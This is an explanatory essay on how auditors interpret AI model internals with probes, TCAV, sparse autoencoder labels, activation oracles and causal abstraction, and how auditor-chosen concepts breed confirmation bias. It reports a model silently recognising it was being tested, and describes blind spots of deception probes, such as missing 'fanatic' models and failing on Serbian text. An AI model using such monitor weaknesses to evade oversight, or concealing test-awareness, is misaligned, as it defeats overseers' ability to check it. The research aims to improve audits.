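# Auditor-chosen concepts in model explanations and the risk of confirmation bias

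## What does it mean to choose the vocabulary of a model's explanation?

An audit of an AI model investigates whether the model has behaviours or aims that its developers did not intend. *AI Deception* (2025) lists three places to look: the data that shaped the model, the answers it gives, and the numbers it computes while producing them. An auditor (a person, a team or another AI agent) who looks at the numbers has to explain in words what the model is doing, and the same numbers can be explained in many ways. The auditor often chooses the vocabulary of the explanation, meaning the concepts it uses, which raises the worry that auditors mainly find what they expected to find.

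Suppose a company has retrained its chat assistant, and an auditor suspects that the new version flatters users. She gathers a few hundred replies that flatter and a few hundred that don't, builds a detector from the difference between the two sets, and runs it on both versions. The new version scores much higher. She reads the twenty top-scoring replies, which are full of lines like "What a wonderful question!", and reports that retraining caused the assistant to flatter users.

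In fact, retraining has made the model more enthusiastic but not more flattering. Its replies gush over the user's question, but just as much over sourdough, prime numbers and a bug in its own code. Nearly all the replies she had sorted as flattering were also enthusiastic, so the detector responds to both. She then read only the replies the detector ranked highest. She never looked at a reply with one quality but not the other, such as an excited reply telling a user that his plan won't work, so nothing in the audit could have shown her that she was wrong.

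Even researchers who study sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user or flattery of the user, differ on what counts as sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) started with nine candidate facets, including excitement. An auditor who adopted that starting list would count an excited reply as partly sycophantic by definition. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes a mode of sycophancy that combines liveliness with low sincerity, so excitement alone would not meet that definition. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that experts recognise unwarranted praise as sycophantic fairly consistently but disagree about many other candidate behaviours. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same reply without either being mistaken.

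### Activations, concepts and probes

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token of text (a word or a piece of one). Auditors want to read activations because a model may compute things that never appear in its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a test of whether the company's model Claude takes destructive actions while coding. Sixteen percent of the time, a tool that translates activations into text found signs that Claude had recognised that it was being tested, but Claude never mentioned this in its replies.

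*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a concept as a regularity the model learned in training, described in words people can understand. A concept can be as simple as "words starting with anti-" or as broad as "legal terms".

To look for one chosen concept, researchers typically use a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept in activations. The auditor's flattery detector was a probe. The simplest kind needs only averages. Write h for an activation, and take one set of examples that show the behaviour and one set that don't:

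w = (average h with the behaviour) − (average h without it)

score of a new activation h = h · w

The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a new activation lies along it. The vector includes every average difference between the two sets, whether or not the auditor had it in mind. If the flattering examples are also the enthusiastic ones, w points towards both flattery and enthusiasm.

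Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this method to separate behaviours that are often grouped under one name. They computed separate directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and praising the user. In the early layers the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 it had dropped to about 0.07. An auditor who took her "sycophantic agreement" direction from an early layer would therefore be measuring agreement in general, including agreement with users who are right. Praise had its own direction across the layers. Adding any one of the three directions to the model's activations, or subtracting it, strongly changed the corresponding behaviour and hardly affected the other two.

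Even this careful study had to choose its vocabulary, and the choice matters for the flattery audit. The study counted all exaggerated praise of the user as sycophantic, without trying to separate out sincere praise.

Researchers with access to a model already have a complete description of what it does, namely every number in every step of the computation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody regards having this description as understanding the model. A usable explanation leaves out almost all of this detail, and its vocabulary determines which parts it keeps.

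Hewitt and colleagues argue that a human word will rarely fit a machine's concept exactly, because people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a 2017 OpenAI model whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. If it is called "sentiment", readers will assume that it behaves like sentiment everywhere. Hewitt and colleagues would instead call it "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. They grant that ordinary language may be able to describe anything, given enough words, but reply that such descriptions would be long and hard to combine. Whether or not new words are needed, an auditor today mostly has to choose among existing ones.

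### Where the auditor's choice enters

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025) distinguishes concepts that researchers specify in advance from concepts they discover in the activations and name afterwards. The auditor influences the vocabulary in both cases, either by choosing the concepts beforehand or by naming them later.

With probes, auditors choose the vocabulary at the start, when they list the concepts to test for. In the flattery audit, the list had one entry. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a fixed list can miss whatever the model has learned that isn't on it. It can also put the wrong name on what it does catch. Suppose researchers fit a probe for "truth" on examples where the true answer is always the answer that the prompt calls for. A probe for "the prescribed answer" would have the same training labels, so, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out, the two are one probe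 with two names. The labels for the two concepts differ only on prompts that call for a lie, where every label flips. Researchers usually measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If the probe has an AUROC of A on these prompts under the name "truth", it has 1 − A under the name "prescribed answer". If A is 0.1, an auditor testing for "truth" concludes that the model has lost track of the truth, while an auditor testing for "the prescribed answer" sees 0.9 from the same probe scores and concludes that the model is tracking its instructions very well.

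An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so the auditor chooses the concepts by wording the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One pair was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question already suggests a motive, and an oracle can build a plausible answer around it while using little information from the activation.

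Other methods start with no concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, a large dictionary of features that together rebuild a model's activations. The features are unnamed, so a person or another model reads the texts on which each feature is most active and writes a label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a feature of the model Llama 3.1 that had been automatically labelled "references to coffee". The feature actually responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote words like "casket". Someone who checked the label only against texts about cafés would have concluded that it was accurate.

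The remaining tools output free text. One is the natural language autoencoder (NLA) that Anthropic used in the coding test, which turns an activation into a paragraph and the paragraph back into an activation. Nobody has to name a concept beforehand, but to count anything, someone has to sort the paragraphs into categories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to measure how often the paragraphs showed awareness of being tested, and they mainly struggled to separate paragraphs that refer to a test from those that merely describe the format of a task. They counted a mention of a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a science benchmark) as awareness, but not a mention of an "Indian chemistry exam format". Two of the researchers graded 186 paragraphs by hand and agreed with their automatic grader on 97% of them.

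This is good evidence that the grader applied the rule as intended, but it doesn't show that the rule picks out awareness. The team tested that by, for instance, rewriting prompts to look more realistic, and the measured awareness stayed level or fell, as it should. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that an internal state that responded only to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. The data fit the category's name, "evaluation awareness", but they also fit names like "artificial prompt" or "benchmark formatting".

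The vocabulary, the questions and the behaviours that the auditor suspects make up the framing of an audit.

### Confirmation bias and prior knowledge

Some framing is unavoidable and is not in itself a bias. The standard definition of confirmation bias, from Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what a person already believes or expects. Later definitions, such as the one in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, add giving too much weight to evidence that agrees with those beliefs. Biased seeking, interpreting and weighting can occur separately.

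Search concerns which evidence a person looks for. Psychologists study it with a task in which participants hear that a job candidate may be an extrovert and then choose interview questions. Some questions presuppose that the candidate is outgoing, and people prone to confirmation bias should prefer those. The flattery auditor did much the same when she read only the replies her probe had ranked highest.

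A person who reads an ambiguous remark has to decide what it means. "What a wonderful question!", for example, could be read as flattery or as high spirits. Model explanations are also open to interpretation, because people may find an explanation easier to understand when it matches their expectations. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that this favours explanations that confirm prior beliefs.

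Weighting concerns how much an item counts once its meaning is settled. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, ran a field experiment on this in a European public employment agency. Counsellors saw an algorithm's estimate of each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, and in half of the job centres they also saw the six features of the jobseeker that contributed most to it. Counsellors' relative confidence in the final assessment rose when those features matched what they themselves treated as strong causes. Wan and colleagues regard the extra confidence as unwarranted because the explanation described the algorithm, not the labour market. Only six job centres took part, and the researchers randomised by centre, so I would not rely on the size of the effect.

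None of this forbids an auditor from using what she knows. The usual benchmark for unbiased reasoning is Bayesian updating, which *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* also uses to model its unbiased agent, and a Bayesian always starts from a prior belief. Say the auditor is 60% sure that retraining produced flattery, and the only rival explanation worth considering is enthusiasm. Say also that a high probe score has a 90% chance of turning up if the assistant flatters and an 80% chance if it is merely enthusiastic. Then:

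odds after the evidence = odds before × (0.9 / 0.8) = 1.5 × 1.125 ≈ 1.69

This comes to about 63%. The score has hardly changed her estimate, and rightly so, because it is not diagnostic, meaning it is about as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. A more sceptical colleague who started at 20% would end at 22%, so the two would still disagree even though both had reasoned properly.

Now suppose she compares flattery with the wrong alternative, an assistant that hasn't changed at all, which would produce a high score only 10% of the time. The ratio becomes 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, the odds become 13.5, and she is 93% sure. Her prior was 60% in both calculations, so the bias comes entirely from the ratio of 9, which makes the evidence seem far stronger than it is.

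Likewise, an auditor can sensibly search first where trouble seems likely, provided she remembers how she found her examples. She would have seen twenty gushing replies at the top of a ranking under either hypothesis.

### The two errors

Auditors can report a behaviour they expected when it is absent and miss the real behaviour because they did not expect it, and both errors occurred in the flattery audit.

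Deception probes show how easily a false report can arise. Some of these probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, close to perfect, on their original tests. *Position* (2026) then stress-tested them on honest material that resembles deception: sarcasm, games where the user asks for wrong answers only, a "medieval peasant" who gets facts wrong in character, and a translator rendering someone else's lie. The probes often flagged this material as deceptive. An auditor who already suspected deception and ran such a probe on a model that often plays characters could easily take the false alarms as confirmation.

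A probe for a concept the auditor chose can also miss harmful behavior that doesn't involve that concept. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a deception probe works only if the model's output conflicts with an internal direction that represents truth. The probe can therefore detect a model that lies, but it misses a "fanatic", a model whose harmful answers agree with what it represents as true, because the fanatic isn't lying.

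Labels can also lead an auditor to miss a behaviour. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested SAE features whose labels describe a topic or meaning, and found that they failed to activate up to four times as often when the same content appeared in Serbian as when it was reworded in English. The labels don't indicate this, so an auditor who relied on a feature labelled "deception" might see no activation in a Serbian conversation and conclude that the model was being honest.

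A miss is probably harder to recover from than a false report. If a report wrongly finds flattery, the overseer, the person responsible for the model's use, will try to fix it and may notice that the assistant gushes as much as ever. Nobody has a reason to check again after a report that misses real flattery.

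## What happens when the real cause is missing from the chosen concepts?

The probe in the flattery audit showed that something in the activations correlated with flattering replies, but not that it affected what the model wrote. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that tests for such an effect, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Like a probe, TCAV starts from concepts that somebody chose beforehand.

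### How TCAV works

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. She goes through four steps.

1. She collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. She doesn't need many: Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images from a search engine for some concepts.
2. She runs both sets through the classifier, records the activations at one layer, and fits a flat boundary that separates the two sets. The vector v at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
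3. For each zebra picture, she calculates how fast the classifier's zebra score h would rise if the activation moved slightly in the direction v:

   S = ∇h · v

4. She counts the zebra pictures for which S is positive. Their share of all zebra pictures is the TCAV score.

A score near 1 means that a push towards "striped" nearly always raises the zebra score. Any set of pictures, however meaningless, yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. (A stricter control runs the test on a network with random weights.)

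Would TCAV have saved the flattery auditor? Say the model has one direction f for flattery and another, e, for enthusiasm, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Say also that only enthusiasm makes the model more likely to write "What a wonderful question!", so that ∇h = c·e for some positive c. Nearly all her flattering examples are enthusiastic, so the vector she fits is a mixture, v = a·f + b·e. Then:

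S = c·e · (a·f + b·e) = c·b

The flattery part has dropped out, but S is positive for every reply as long as b is positive. "Flattery" therefore gets a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible, in a model whose output doesn't respond to flattery at all. The 500 repetitions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they replace only the random examples, and the mixture comes from the flattering ones, which stay the same.

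### How a listed concept takes the credit

The same mixing occurs in real data such as CelebA, a collection of face photos in which beards and neckties appear almost only in pictures of men. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues, who fitted CAVs for both and found that they pointed in nearly the same direction. Steering an image generator towards "necktie" also gave people facial hair. A method that scores one concept at a time counts whatever the two share towards both scores, so it can rate a concept as important even if the model never used it.

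High accuracy doesn't show that a probe is detecting the concept it was built to find. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that tend to accompany it. The "truth" probes from the previous section are an even clearer example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compares two that scored perfectly on held-out examples of the kind used to fit them. On the same trials, designed to separate truth from the prescribed answer, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. An auditor who looked only at the held-out examples would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

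In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained image classifiers to tell doctors from nurses and basketball players from volleyball players, varying how strongly gender predicted the class in the training data. They then tested whether TCAV would detect the bias. For the concepts "man" and "woman" they downloaded 100 pictures each from a Google image search, and only later noticed that most of the people in them were white. The concepts got higher scores for volleyball players but not for basketball players, which Tong and Kagal attribute to the concepts having measured race along with gender. That explanation is inferred from the pattern of scores, but it is hard to dispute their general point that each concept is really a bag of concepts, and that "man" may include a white shirt and an office.

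The scores were also a poor guide to how biased a classifier was. When three quarters of the doctors in the training data were men and three quarters of the nurses were women, accuracy differed between the groups by 3.7 percentage points, but the TCAV scores for "man" and "woman" differed by 37.5 points on average. When all the doctors were men and all the nurses were women, the accuracy gap rose about fivefold, to 19.4 points, but the gap in scores rose only to 44.

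Better examples can prevent some of this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends drawing the examples with and without the concept from the same class, so that the class's other defining features are equally common in both sets. Kim and colleagues suggest fitting a vector between two related concepts instead of between one concept and random examples. For example, the auditor could fit one between sober flattery and enthusiasm without flattery. The auditor could also separate the directions after fitting them, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) does, or score all the concepts jointly, as *ICON decomposition* proposes.

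Except for the same-class rule, these remedies work only on concepts that somebody has named. If enthusiasm isn't on the list, joint scoring can't give it any credit. The same-class rule can also fail, because flattering and plain replies to the same question can still differ in enthusiasm. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a CAV can also depend strongly on the examples without the concept, even though analysts choose those examples rather arbitrarily.

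### What leaving out a rival does to the conclusion

The previous section showed that evidence looks stronger than it is when an auditor compares her hypothesis with the wrong alternative. The size of this error depends on how likely the missing alternative was before she saw the evidence. The numbers below are invented.

An auditor gives flattery a probability of 0.5. Her probe fires 95% of the time if the assistant flatters. The only alternative she considers is that nothing has changed, in which case the probe gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The probe fires:

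P(flattery) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

Now let the only alternative be enthusiasm, which fires the probe 80% of the time:

P(flattery) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

A sensible auditor would allow for both alternatives. The next table keeps flattery at 0.5 and divides the other half between them.

| Enthusiasm, before | No change, before | Flattery, after the probe fires |
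|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.54 |

An auditor who gives enthusiasm only a 5% chance ends up with 12% doubt, compared with 5% for one who never thought of it. Including a rival concept therefore matters even if the auditor finds it implausible.

A figure like "5% false alarms" usually comes from a test set, and it holds only for the alternatives in that set. For example, the deception probes in *Position* had near-perfect test results that didn't carry over to honest sarcasm. An auditor who had put the original error rate into Bayes' rule would have become far too confident, even with correct arithmetic.

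A second test can separate the two explanations. Suppose the auditor runs her probe on replies that don't concern the user, such as answers about prime numbers. The probe should fire, say, 10% of the time if the assistant flatters and 80% of the time if it is merely enthusiastic. The probability she assigns to flattery then falls from 0.54 to 0.13 if the probe fires and rises to 0.84 if it doesn't. But this test only makes sense to someone who has enthusiasm in mind, and an auditor who is already 95% sure has little reason to run another test.

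### When no listed concept responds

In the cases so far, the explanation credited a listed concept with an effect that something else caused. A model can also rely on a cause that does not visibly change the scores of the listed concepts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting the cause. For one task, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, then trained classifiers to estimate bone age from the X-rays. Other classifiers learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The team counted a classifier as reliant only if adding the planted signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the marked class.

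When the concept list included the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected them, but it had difficulty detecting the blur even when blur was on the list. When the list contained only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores of a classifier that relied on one of these features did not differ significantly from those of a normal classifier. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an auditor could not have used them to detect the reliance.

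Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. In the unwarned group, no explanation method led to a clear rejection of the defective classifier. In the warned group, only TCAV users rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

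The other medians weaken this result for TCAV. Warned TCAV users gave the normal classifier a median rating of 3, while unwarned ones gave the defective classifier a 3 and the normal one a 4. Both groups therefore rated the normal classifier one point above the defective one. The warning may have only made TCAV users more suspicious of both classifiers, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

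*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) revisited the question with a measure that can compare all kinds of explanation methods. It concluded, more hopefully, that some of them may be effective at detecting spurious correlations that nobody knew about. But that doesn't help an auditor whose explanation consists of scores for a list of concepts that leaves out the tag.

Even with a good list of concepts, the explanation can change with the example images used to define them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same scene classifier using two collections of images in which people had labelled the objects. The main concepts behind "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with one collection, but were plaything and road with the other. The team also used each collection to label 123 of the classifier's neurons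 (its individual units), and 60 of them received very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second.

The CAVs also differed between the collections. For 32 concepts that both collections covered, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, which makes them almost unrelated. Yet both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88 on their own collections. This is possible because two quite different directions can both pick out dogs, but it means that a TCAV score for "dog" may depend on which collection the analyst used. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused the low similarity. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other. When the first collection was used,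 "dog" was among the top concepts for recognising a cornfield.

### What fixed lists are good for

A fixed list is easy to check. If an auditor publishes her concepts and examples, a colleague can repeat the test, notice that all the flattering replies are excited, and run it again with calmer ones. Tong and Kagal could find the problem with their gender concepts because the concepts were folders of pictures that anyone could look through.

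Fixed lists also make it easier to compare models. If an overseer runs the same examples through the old and new versions of an assistant, a change in the scores can't be due to different wording by the auditor. She still has to check that the probe separates the same test cases in both versions, because retraining may have changed what the fitted direction picks up.

A concept list that includes a risk somebody has already identified is the right tool for checking that risk. In the X-ray experiment, TCAV detected the tag when tested for it and didn't falsely report it in classifiers that ignored it. Methods that highlight important pixels often highlighted the tag even when the classifier wasn't using it.

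An auditor who chooses the concepts may still get results she doesn't expect. When Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, it gave useful information where the model diverged from a specialist's knowledge. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) regard the freedom to choose the vocabulary as a strength, since specialists can add the concepts of their field and teachers can pick words their students know.

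These are good reasons to use a list, but a clean result doesn't mean that nothing is wrong. It covers only the listed concepts, as represented by these examples, and the blurred X-rays show that it may not even cover all of those concepts.

### Can a completeness measure find the gap?

If a list of concepts might lack the real cause, it seems natural to measure its completeness, or how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for. Canizales and colleagues erase every listed concept from the activation for an image and check whether the classifier changes its answer. Their completeness score is the share of images for which it does. If the classifier still answers "truck", it must be using something that the erasure didn't remove, and the list is probably too short.

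One experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, used three methods of erasing concepts. Erasing the 150 words that were most active on the images changed at least 75% of the answers under every method. Erasing the 150 words that are most frequent in image captions changed less than 37.5% under two of the methods, and it took 650 words to reach 75%. The choice of words therefore matters a great deal, and the share of answers that change can reveal a bad choice.

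The erasure test can also be misleading, because its result depends on the erasing method. With a list of 50 words, one method changed 87.5% of the answers and the other two changed fewer than half. Erasing a concept also removes part of anything that overlaps with it. One of the three methods, which the team designed, removes everything that lies along any listed concept. CLIP's activations contain 512 numbers, so erasing 512 words with independent vectors this way would leave only zeros for every image. Any such list would get a nearly perfect score, even if the model used none of its words. The poor result for the 150 frequent words suggests that the test is not that lenient at the list sizes the team used.

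A longer list is also harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to identify the listed concepts in images. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts when the list had 8 and 57% when it had 32, and most wanted no more than 32. Canizales and colleagues partly avoid this problem by searching a long list for short explanations, most with 8 concepts or fewer.

Some completeness measures use a second model to predict the original model's answer from the concept scores, and this second model can learn to recover the answer even when the concepts are meaningless. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested a measure that trains a small network with about a million parameters to do this. They applied it to a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the classifier's final layer, and to one made of random concepts with random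 importances. Any reasonable measure should score the perfect explanation higher, but the network recovered the classifier's top answer 9% of the time from the perfect explanation and 97.6% of the time from the random one. With a different training objective, it recovered the answer about 6% of the time from each, so the measure still didn't distinguish them.

Kumar and Ahuja's replacement measure adds up the concept scores, weighted by their stated importance, and compares the total with the classifier's output for every class, not only the top one. It gives the perfect explanation a perfect score and the random one a very bad score. They used it on seven methods that find their own concepts, and none reproduced the classifier's output faithfully. One method got the top answer right 98.9% of the time, but its probabilities were far off, with an error of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving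 the methods more concepts didn't always help. The study covers only a model's final layer, but the warning about flexible measures applies equally to concept lists that people choose.

Making an explanation more complete can even make its labels less accurate. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed list of phrases such as "has feathers" and gives each one the direction that CLIP assigns to its text. Training then adjusts the directions to reproduce CLIP's predictions while keeping them close to the phrases. With 100 times the usual weight on reproducing predictions, accuracy on familiar classes rose from 69.9% to 70.6%, the same as CLIP's own, but unrelated concepts began to appear in the explanations. The directions had moved away from the meaning of their labels, which stayed the same.

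Canizales and colleagues also found that when CLIP correctly identified satellite images of farmland with annual crops, the explanations that covered the most images included "fairy" and "coal". The team treats irrelevant concepts like these as signs that a model relies on spurious features. This may be right in some cases, but it seems more likely that "fairy" overlaps with some colour or texture for which the list had no word. "Fairy" is obviously out of place in a satellite image, but a more plausible stand-in, such as "soil", would probably have gone unnoticed.

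Suppose again that the assistant's output depends only on enthusiasm, that the list contains only flattery, and that the two have a correlation of 0.95 in the replies the auditor collected. The best prediction from flattery alone then explains 0.95² ≈ 90% of the variation in the output. An overseer who sees "90% complete" is unlikely to suspect that flattery has no effect. On a new set of replies in which flattery and enthusiasm are unrelated, the figure drops to zero. Completeness is therefore worth measuring on data that separates the listed concepts from the unlisted ones they may be standing in for, but someone has to think of those unlisted concepts before collecting such data.

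## Can an auditor find almost any concept in almost any network?

The flexible network in Kumar and Ahuja's test recovered a classifier's answers from random concepts because it could compute those answers itself. Causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out an algorithm that an auditor has proposed, has the same weakness. It looks safer because it changes the network's activations and checks the output, and changing something the network ignores should have no effect. But if the auditor may match algorithm and network in any way she likes, almost any algorithm fits.

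### How causal abstraction works

Suppose a network takes four shapes as input, a left pair and a right pair. It should answer "yes" if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" otherwise. An auditor suspects that the network first checks each pair and then compares the two results. She tests this in five steps.

1. She writes her idea down as an algorithm with two variables, L (does the left pair match?) and R (does the right pair match?).
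2. She picks the part of the network's activations that she thinks stands for L.
3. She runs the network on a base input, say square, square, circle, star. Here L is "yes" and R is "no", so the answer is "no". She also runs it on a source input whose left pair differs.
4. She copies the part for L from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. In the algorithm, L and R are now both "no", so the answer should flip to "yes".
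5. She repeats this for thousands of pairs of inputs. The share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

Networks rarely keep a variable in neurons of its own. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network trained on this very task, in which researchers couldn't find the algorithm by swapping groups of neurons. They found it after rotating the activation space, which turns each new coordinate into a mixture of neurons. In general, the auditor uses an alignment map φ, a reversible recoding of the activation h into another list of the same length, and makes the swap there:

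h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the entries for L taken from φ(h_source))

The usual procedure, distributed alignment search, trains the map φ to make the swaps have the effects that the auditor's proposed algorithm predicts. Because training fits the map to whatever algorithm she proposed, a high IIA is evidence for that algorithm only if the same training would have failed with a wrong one.

### The alignment theorem

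Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it need not fail. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
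3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a suitable map. Since the inputs are countable, so are the activations that can occur at a layer, and they leave nearly all of the space of possible activations unused. The map first recodes each activation that can occur as a new list of numbers, any one of which identifies the activation. A single number is then enough to determine which input the network received, and hence the value of any variable the auditor cares about.

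A swap produces a list with entries from two different inputs. Those entries identify both inputs and so determine what the algorithm would answer. The map must then turn the mixed list back into an activation, and it can be defined to return one that makes the network give the same answer. There are always more such activations available, because if one activation produces an answer, so do all activations close enough to it, and there are uncountably many of those.

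The map works like a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. Its construction doesn't depend on how the network gets its own answers, so a perfect IIA is no evidence of how the network gets them. The theorem applies to an idealised network with infinitely precise activations, and it doesn't show that the map could be learned from data. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

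### Random networks that pass the test

To see how much of this happens in practice, the team trained maps of increasing complexity. They began with the matching-pairs task and a small network of three layers with 16 units each. With rotations, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, which an auditor might take to mean that the network handles L and R earlier. With a flexible nonlinear map, that drop disappeared and IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex map also reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

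The second task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. Flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including the one before training.

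The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because a random network doesn't solve the task. The map probably solves it instead. A random network scrambles a sentence without destroying the information in it, so a flexible map can compute who gave the mango and then set an activation that makes the network output the other name.

A further test, which used different names for training and testing, supports this reading. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. With new names, the maps for the untrained network failed, while for the trained network the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. An auditor who had stopped at the ordinary test set would have concluded that the untrained network had an algorithm for tracking who gives what to whom.

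Even the flexible maps failed to fit some algorithms. One candidate for the matching-pairs task copies the first shape and works out the rest in one step, and its IIA stayed near 50%. Trained on 1.28 million examples, the map got no more than 55% of them right. Trained on 1,000, it got more than 99% right, presumably by memorising them. So although the theorem holds for any algorithm, what an auditor can find in practice is limited by the size of the map and the amount of data.

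### Which maps should count?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which most researchers use anyway. This assumes that networks store variables along directions in activation space. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that is stored in any other way, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use a nonlinear code. But most of the searches used linear tools, which makes the lack of counterexamples weaker evidence. In the mango experiment, scores under linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely, but they sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task.

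Auditors could instead allow any map but penalise complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on these tasks only by memorising which word has which label. If a probe is good at grammar and almost as good at the control task, its success at grammar is weak evidence about the network. Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, but they don't determine how much accuracy an auditor should give up for a simpler probe. According to Sutter and colleagues, nobody has found a principled answer for alignment maps either. An auditor who penalises complexity also assumes that whatever the network does is simple by the auditor's measure.

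An auditor can avoid part of the problem by reporting the whole curve of score against map size instead of choosing one map. As the largest Pythia model was trained, smaller maps became sufficient, until maps with one or two layers scored perfectly. The random network needed a much larger map. That difference is evidence about training even if nobody can say which map size is right.

Requiring the map to generalise is the most promising reply, because it separated the trained network from the random one. But it assumes that the auditor knows which changes an explanation should hold under. Only in hindsight is it clear that new sentences were too easy a test and new names were hard enough. In the flattery audit from the first section, the easy test would use new replies that both gush and flatter, and the hard test would use replies that gush about prime numbers without flattering.

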